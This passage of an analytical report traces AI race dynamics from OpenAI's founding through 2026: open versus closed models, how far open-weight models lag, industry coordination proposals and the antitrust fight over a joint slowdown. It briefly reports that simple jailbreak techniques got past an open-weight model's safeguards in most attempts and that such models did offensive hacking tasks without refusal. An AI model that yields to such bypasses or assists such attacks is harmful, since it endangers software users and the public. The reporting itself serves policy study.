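Transformer reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. It also reports that Zhipu, a Chinese company that does say it is pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market launch, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The writer is working with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a paper about the same subject, so the article isn't independent confirmation, but China's plan is public and anyone can check it.

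*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as calling it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes the claim that China is racing for that advantage. He and Loke wrote that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using the threat of China to argue against regulation.

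Even the best-known critic of talk about an AI race came to accept that laboratories were racing, although he was describing 2025. His argument counts much more strongly against the idea of a race between countries. According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China began in 2017, which is too late for them to have started AI governance research.

His account of how a story can become true also fits the founding of OpenAI. In 2015 Altman and Musk feared that Google would build AGI first, so they created a competitor. Within three months Musk was demanding urgency because DeepMind might win. Unlike the story about China, theirs began with a fact, since DeepMind was trying to build general AI. But they could not know whether DeepMind would have hurried if they had left it alone. Both men had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which described how competing teams might be tempted to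 neglect safety. If the book helped convince them that a race was coming, then writing about races had begun to influence the laboratories before the laboratories gave researchers a new reason to write about races.

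## Whether openness was the change that mattered

Even if no lab was giving up safety for speed, OpenAI may have changed how much AI research was public. Bostrom, Krakovna and Brundage all worked on openness in the year after the launch. The change they were studying was real only if OpenAI's promise to share affected what AI developers published, or would publish once their systems became powerful.

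### A new promise and an old habit

The large laboratories already published their research as a matter of course, so OpenAI was doing what its rivals did when it wrote papers and released code. Bostrom noted that ideas also spread as staff and interns moved between laboratories.

The founders' promise to share AI that nobody had built yet was more unusual. A company could publish a paper on image recognition without promising to share an AGI. Drafts of the launch statement in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that the founders had this broader kind of sharing in mind. Three days before the launch, Musk's version and Altman's revision both included the phrase "as broadly as possible" to describe how AI technology should be disseminated. Neither contained the word "safely", so somebody added it in the last three days.

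OpenAI's launch therefore had less effect on what laboratories did than on what a leading laboratory said it would do. Those stated plans were still reasonable to study, because Bostrom was mainly worried about the final stage of a race, and a promise about that stage mattered more to his argument than any paper OpenAI could publish in 2016.

### How OpenAI became less open

In March 2016, Brockman drafted a reply to Wired's fact-checker. He left room for OpenAI to hold back dangerous technology but promised that "in all cases" it would give away all the benefits of its research. Musk approved the wording. The fact-checker also asked whether putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection against a dangerous one in private hands. Brockman repeated the founders' idea that many AIs of similar strength could restrain a bad actor, and added that he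 wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

By 2017 the founders were more worried about computing power. In June, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In July he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted OpenAI to have 5,000 as soon as possible and an "overwhelming hardware advantage" later, perhaps through exclusive access to a new kind of chip. Eighteen months earlier he had worried about what someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware might do with published research.

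That same month Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plan and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and suggested turning OpenAI into a for-profit research and hardware business in 2018 and later into a government project. Neither man mentioned publishing, but people who fear that a foreign government will obtain their work probably don't plan to give it to everyone.

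In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. OpenAI had already warned in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. The danger it described with GPT-2 was deliberate misuse, which is closer to Levy's Dr. Evil than to Alexander's careless Dr. Amoral. OpenAI soon had a commercial reason for secrecy too, because in March 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors and pay them a limited profit.

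OpenAI withheld far more about GPT-4 in March 2023 than it had about GPT-2. It had explained how it built GPT-2 and delayed releasing the weights, but it did not release GPT-4's weights. The GPT-4 technical report gave test results and described safety work, but left out the model's size and design, the training data, the training method and the amount of computing used. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders have had to estimate the missing figures, and the research group Epoch AI's figure for the training is about 2 × 10^25 calculations.

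In August 2025 OpenAI released its first downloadable language models since GPT-2, but the release made little difference to its lead. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 141 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. That roughly matched o3-mini, which OpenAI was already selling in January and which scored nearly 142. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss-120b without its weights, scored 150. Gpt-oss-120b was also not clearly the best downloadable model. One that the Chinese company Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored about 146, although the margins of error overlap.

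### What the early critics got right

The critics may have attacked a policy that OpenAI's leaders already meant to drop. Sutskever's January 2016 email and Altman's proposed bylaw on dangerous technology, which he planned to refer to in researchers' employment contracts, support this reading. When OpenAI defended its record against Musk in 2024, it pointed to the free version of its chatbot, which hundreds of millions of people used. The company had kept Altman's promise to Levy to make its work usable by everyone, but not his promise to make it open source.

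Bostrom's paper holds up better on this reading than Alexander's essay does. Alexander feared what would happen if OpenAI kept its promise to be open. Bostrom also considered a laboratory that starts open and closes later, as OpenAI did.

In hindsight, the critics were right about the danger but wrong to expect it from OpenAI. OpenAI stopped publishing its best work, and other companies, most of them Chinese, began releasing the weights of very capable models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a later paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, addresses this newer situation and traces the debate to recent decisions by leading laboratories to release their models or restrict access to them. By then researchers could study actual releases, whereas Bostrom had worked mostly from a promise of openness.

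Another difference is that the newer releases share model weights, whereas Bostrom was writing mainly about code, algorithms and ideas, which help a competitor build its next system. Weights let people run and modify an existing system even if they don't know how to train another. Releasing weights is therefore more likely to put a capable system in careless hands, while publishing methods does more to help a rival catch up.

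### How far behind open-weight models are

If the critics were right about the danger, the best open-weight models should be close enough behind the leading models that a leading developer would risk losing its lead by pausing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) scored each major open-weight model on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models had been two to six months behind at release, so Kimi's result was not an outlier.

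Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that had models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart advised caution because some scores came from only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

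The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. The gap was nearly seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up on its tests.

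*How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the gap look too small.

Bostrom gives a hypothetical example in which the leading developer needs six more months to make its AI safe. The table below applies this example to the numbers above, assuming that the leader pauses for six months while open-weight developers keep improving at the leader's previous pace.

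| Comparison | Gap | Leader's position after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, best open-weight model | 3 months | 3 months behind |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | From 2 months behind to 1 month ahead |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | From level to 1 month ahead |
| *How far behind are open models?*, secret questions | 8–10 months | 2–4 months ahead |

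A gap this short would leave room for a pause of a few weeks but would limit a longer one. Nobody knows how long the control work would take, and it may take much more or much less than six months.

### The rivals that share nothing

A leader that paused would probably lose its place to another closed developer long before an open-weight model caught up. Mantell and Stewart reported that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of Epoch AI's general index with 169 points. Google's best model had 166. Earlier in the year, a gap of eight points had corresponded to about four months, so Google was perhaps six weeks behind.

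These companies publish much less about their best models than laboratories did in 2016, yet they are still almost level in capability. Bostrom expected openness to bring competitors closer together, and it may have done so, since they all built on years of published research. But the gap has not widened again under secrecy. Researchers still change employers, and several companies can afford enormous numbers of chips.

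One developer did hold back a model in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which the paper describes as a comparable danger. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has reason to stress that danger. Epoch AI scored GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so it had not fully caught up.

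A closed competitor arrived much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and it scored only three points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Customers had to use it through OpenAI's own service, where the company could watch for misuse and block people. Anthropic's restraint therefore gained about five months before attackers could download something similar, but hardly any lead over OpenAI. It was also weaker than the restraint Bostrom had in mind, because Anthropic delayed general release without stopping work on better models.

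### What the gap leaves out

Raschka warned that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader has a much better unreleased model, its real lead is longer than any of these figures. But open-weight developers also have their models before they publish the weights, which shortens the gap between the companies. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

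The figures also come from a period when the leaders kept improving their models. Followers can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and they can copy a product once someone has shown that it works. If they depend heavily on this help, a leader that paused and kept its newest model private would slow them down too, and the last column of the table would be too pessimistic. If they rely mainly on their own ideas and computers, they would keep catching up during the pause.

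Models with similar scores can differ in usefulness. Mantell and Stewart described a trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. No model met Epoch's standards reliably, but open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled fairly well. Old tests can also make models look closer than they are. On a set of tests from the GPT-4 period, SemiAnalysis gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5 points and the open-weight DeepSeek V3 94.1, on a scale where the best result was 100, so a better model could not have scored much higher than either.

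None of these tests measures how close anyone is to the superintelligence Bostrom wrote about. If AI began to do most of the research, a three-month lead on current tasks might disappear or grow very quickly.

### Open weights and competition

Alexander had argued that publication lets the most careless person set the pace. Open-weight models partly fit this description. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. AISI also estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models it resembled.

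In Alexander's story, though, the careful developer loses its lead because it publishes its own design. In 2026 the careful developers kept their designs secret, and less careful ones built their own anyway, although they might have been even closer behind if OpenAI had explained how it made GPT-4.

People who study open models disagree about how much harm the short gap between closed and open models does. In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting one company's model no longer achieved much. AISI treats the gap as useful time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get free ones. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview suggest that a few months can help defenders.

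Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took a calmer view. He had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public from the start, with more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of danger. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this, though nervously, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. Epoch AI had by then used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Lambert pointed out that an attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website. The dispute is about misuse by people, and evidence on either side has little bearing on the risk of an AI escaping control.

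Open-weight models may also push the leaders to hurry for commercial reasons. Lambert described open models in his newsletter, Interconnects, as being in "perpetual catch-up". Once an open model can do a task, customers can get it done far more cheaply, so they pay for the best closed models to do what open ones can't yet do. If a closed company stopped improving its product, people would eventually be able to get an equivalent almost free. Lambert later argued there, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), that the long-term future of open models depended more on economics than on ability. If he is right, the followers could fall further behind because they run out of money, whatever the leaders publish.

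The pattern of releases fits the model by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, in which a team that is well behind gains most from giving its work away. The developers at the front keep their best weights private, and most of the strong open-weight models come from companies behind them. OpenAI was open when it was new and far behind Google, and became closed as it moved ahead. It might also have become closed because it grew more worried about safety as its models improved, so its behaviour alone does not reveal its motives.

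Open weights would matter most if the closed developers agreed to pause together. In 2025, Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models and many more of open ones. An agreement among the four would remove the competition that now limits each of them most. But unless the open-weight developers joined, the agreement might hold for only three to seven months before others caught up, and as AISI points out, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

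## What research on coordination followed, and what prompted it

From 2017 onward, several groups proposed ways for AI developers to cooperate on safety. None of the main early works cites OpenAI's launch, or its rivalry with DeepMind, as the reason cooperation had become necessary. If the launch had prompted this research, we would expect at least some of them to do so. However, OpenAI produced two of these works, so it contributed to the research as well as being something that may have prompted it.

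### The Asilomar principle on racing

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference at Asilomar, California, which led to a list of 23 principles for AI. Under the principle on race avoidance, teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". The one-sentence principle doesn't define corner cutting or suggest how anyone could check for it, and "teams" could mean companies, universities or governments.

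Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, explained on FLI's website that August that developers are tempted to hurry because whoever makes a breakthrough first gets money, prestige and market power. Conn quoted Musk, who still co-chaired OpenAI, as saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. Conn had posted OpenAI's founding statement on the same website on launch day, but did not mention OpenAI in this article. Conn wrote about rivalry among companies in general, and about Chinese companies trying to catch up with American and European ones.

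The people Conn interviewed disagreed about how hard cooperation would be. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, thought sacrificing safety in a race made sense only for someone who expected to get most of the benefits. Greene's reasoning doesn't cover a developer that hurries because it thinks its rivals are reckless, which is how Alexander had interpreted OpenAI. John Havens of the engineering body IEEE was more hopeful and argued that companies that took safety standards seriously would find ways to earn customers' trust.

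### GoodAI's workshop and prize

GoodAI, a Prague company trying to build general AI, made race avoidance the subject of a public competition. To prepare for it, the company and the AI Roadmap Institute held a workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of GoodAI reported two main concerns: that developers in a race might neglect safety or break agreements, and that only a few people might share in the benefits.

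Some people there preferred to manage a race instead of preventing it, because competition can focus people's efforts and bring out the best solutions. The report's working assumption was that developers in 2017 were competing for talent and for gradually better narrow AI, a contest with no single winner. In perhaps 15 years, a race might begin for a general AI that could improve itself, and the winner might take everything. Its picture of 2017 fits fairly well with what the laboratories' private emails later revealed about hiring, although some of OpenAI's leaders already feared that a single winner would emerge.

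Rosa and colleagues wanted developers to build trust by being open about their goals and consistent in their actions. They also thought that coming second had to be acceptable, and suggested that every developer imagine somebody else building advanced AI first. Developers would then probably all write rules that protected the losers. The competition was due to open on 18 January 2018. Anyone could submit any number of entries, each with a two-page summary, proposing either solutions or better ways to analyse the problem.

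The report names neither OpenAI nor DeepMind. Earlier theory is its most likely inspiration, since GoodAI had called a previous workshop *Avoiding the Precipice*, which resembles the title of the 2013 race model. The workshop may also have influenced later research. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh both attended, and they wrote their paper on the dangers of race rhetoric the following month. Participants at the workshop had also worried that alarming media coverage would do harm.

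### The OpenAI Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which contains the most specific promise any leading laboratory had made about a race. It says OpenAI is worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It then sets out what OpenAI will do if another project gets there first:

- The other project must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".
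- It must come close to building AGI before OpenAI does.
- OpenAI will then "stop competing with and start assisting this project".
- OpenAI will work out the details case by case, but it would typically act once the project had a "better-than-even chance" of succeeding within two years.

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

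The promise could help in the situation Bostrom described, where a developer needs six months to make its AI safe but is only two months ahead. If the runner-up joins the leader and the next competitor is more than six months behind, the leader has time to finish the work. The promise does not cover a careless leader, which was the case that most worried Alexander.

The promise also leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival qualifies. Two laboratories could both make it and keep racing if each thought itself the more careful. Forecasts of AGI vary so much that OpenAI could honestly dispute whether a rival had an even chance of building it within two years. Until OpenAI agreed that a rival qualified, it would keep competing, since the Charter says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence.

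OpenAI said the Charter reflected a strategy it had refined over two years with advice from people inside and outside the organisation. Those two years began in the spring of 2016, when Bostrom had just finished a paper suggesting that competitors pledge to collaborate. The Charter's promise closely resembles his suggestion, but the Charter credits nobody. It also doesn't mention the complaint that OpenAI had made a race more likely, though the promise is a reasonable answer to it.

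In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the company's attempts to give itself good incentives. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company and left the promise out. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause unchanged. It is therefore unclear whether the promise still applies, so rivals can't rely much on it.

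### Why AI companies may take too little care

The most detailed early study of cooperation between AI companies also came from OpenAI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why the usual incentives to make safe products might not be enough for AI. In most industries, customers pay more for safe products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish companies that break the rules.

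They gave several reasons. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex AI system is, and developers and regulators may not know either. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. A very large disaster could cost more than the company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Strict national rules may drive companies abroad. And if AI improved in a sudden leap, one developer could gain an enormous advantage before customers, courts or regulators could respond.

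Competition makes all of this worse if the first company has an advantage. Askell and colleagues admitted that it might not, because latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and they described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They did not assume that a race must have an end point, since companies continually trying to stay ahead of one another are also under pressure to hurry.

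Drug companies also gain from moving quickly, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. The paper attributes this to regulation, lawsuits and customers, which have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. On this view, AI is unusual because a developer can still leave other people to bear much of the harm its mistakes cause.

### When cooperation pays

Formal race models let each team choose from a range of precautions. Askell and colleagues used a simpler game, in which two companies each either take adequate care ("cooperate") or don't ("defect"). This makes it easier to see what would have to change for a company to take care. The payoffs below are invented and show what one company gets in each case.

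| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both took care. If a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will take care, then taking care is worth 3*p* on average, while cutting corners is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2. Cutting corners is worth more for every value of *p*, so the company will do it even if it trusts its rival completely.

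Now suppose that fines, lawsuits and lost customers take 1.5 from any company that cuts corners. Cutting corners is then worth only 2*p* + 0.5, and the company should take care if *p* is above 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other will. The company's best choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival, which made no difference before the penalty. With a penalty above 2, the company should take care whatever it expects its rival to do.

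Askell and colleagues named five things that make cooperation more likely:

| Factor | What the company expects | Something that could help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Its rivals will probably take care | Explaining decisions and letting outsiders visit |
| Shared upside | It gains a lot if everyone takes care | Joint projects with wide benefits |
| Low exposure | It loses little if it alone takes care | Shared solutions to safety problems |
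| Low advantage | It gains little if it alone cuts corners | Fines and legal liability |
| Shared downside | It does badly if everyone cuts corners | Accurate information about the dangers |

Dealing with the same rivals repeatedly also encourages cooperation, because a company that cuts corners can expect the others to retaliate later. Very rapid progress would weaken this effect, since the companies might get only one chance to cooperate.

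The paper recommends correcting false beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, doing joint research, letting outsiders oversee more of the work, and rewarding careful developers, for instance with early access to new computing hardware. Askell and colleagues cited Bostrom and Krakovna on openness and agreed that developers should withhold some things. They suggested that rivals take turns opening up gradually, so that nobody risks much at any step.

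They also compared self-regulation in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. The nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. If so, AI companies may not be able to solve the problem by themselves.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the game leaves out a lot. Companies can take more or less care over safety, a company may neglect it unintentionally, and rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its commitments.

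### Coordination research from inside OpenAI

Askell and colleagues took their account of how races erode safety from the 2013 model. They also cited Bostrom's work, Dafoe's research agenda and the Asilomar principles. They presented OpenAI as an example of good practice, for its Charter's promise and its gradual release of GPT-2. The paper does not mention the 2015 launch. In the acknowledgments, Askell and colleagues thanked Shulman and Muehlhauser, who had both written about AI arms races before OpenAI existed.

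The paper doesn't mention the launch, but that is weak evidence, because employees have an obvious reason not to name their employer as the cause of a dangerous race. The argument that incentives cause the race also suits a company in OpenAI's position, since it implies that any developer would face the same pressure.

Brundage's career is better evidence. He was interested in competition between companies before OpenAI was founded, and he brought that interest with him when he moved there from FHI.

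OpenAI may still have made a difference by employing Brundage. Its launch alarmed outsiders, but by 2019 it had also produced a rich laboratory that paid people to study how laboratories could cooperate and let them see one from the inside. How much this mattered depends on what these researchers would otherwise have done. Brundage could probably have written a similar paper at FHI, but it is less clear that Askell and Hadfield would have joined him.

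### Competition law and the 2026 slowdown

Askell and colleagues wrote that joint research had to comply with antitrust law. Competition between companies usually benefits the public, so the law restricts agreements between rivals to compete less. For guidance, they cited rules on collaboration that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued in 2000. The agencies later withdrew these rules without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about this and asked the agencies for new guidance on AI safety. By July 2026 the agencies were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

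Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust action could deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information. Lawfare made a similar argument in March 2026 and discussed a joint safety evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the evaluation covered only models already released to the public. Antitrust worries may explain that limit, but companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from a competitor.

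The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed that day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that Amodei wanted the US government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Huamani attributed the talk of a slowdown to growing concern about AI escaping human control, a much more recent cause than the events of 2015.

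Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives subscribers less for their money. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. That may be a weakness, since people can publicly support the same idea without having agreed to carry it out.

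The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but in the 2019 game, a company that takes care alone gets the worst payoff. The complaint itself cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, which, if granted, would let them act together lawfully.

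A slowdown is harder to defend under antitrust law than most of what Askell and colleagues had proposed. They stressed that companies could cooperate on safety while still competing in research, whereas Amodei wanted to coordinate the pace of research itself. The Charter's promise might face the same difficulty, because OpenAI would have to agree with a competitor to stop competing.

Politicians were mostly hostile to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an exemption for AI to a defence bill, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep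 out new competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also called the request a ruse, though they proposed their own structure for safety talks.

Antitrust experts disagree about whether such talks need an exemption, agency guidance, or neither. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of specialists. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One wanted no special treatment and preferred that the government regulate AI in advance. Another thought any explicit coordination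 would need either guidance or an exemption.

One panellist doubted that regulators could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected that defence. If judges treat AI the same way, companies that agreed to slow down could not justify their agreement just by showing that it made AI safer.
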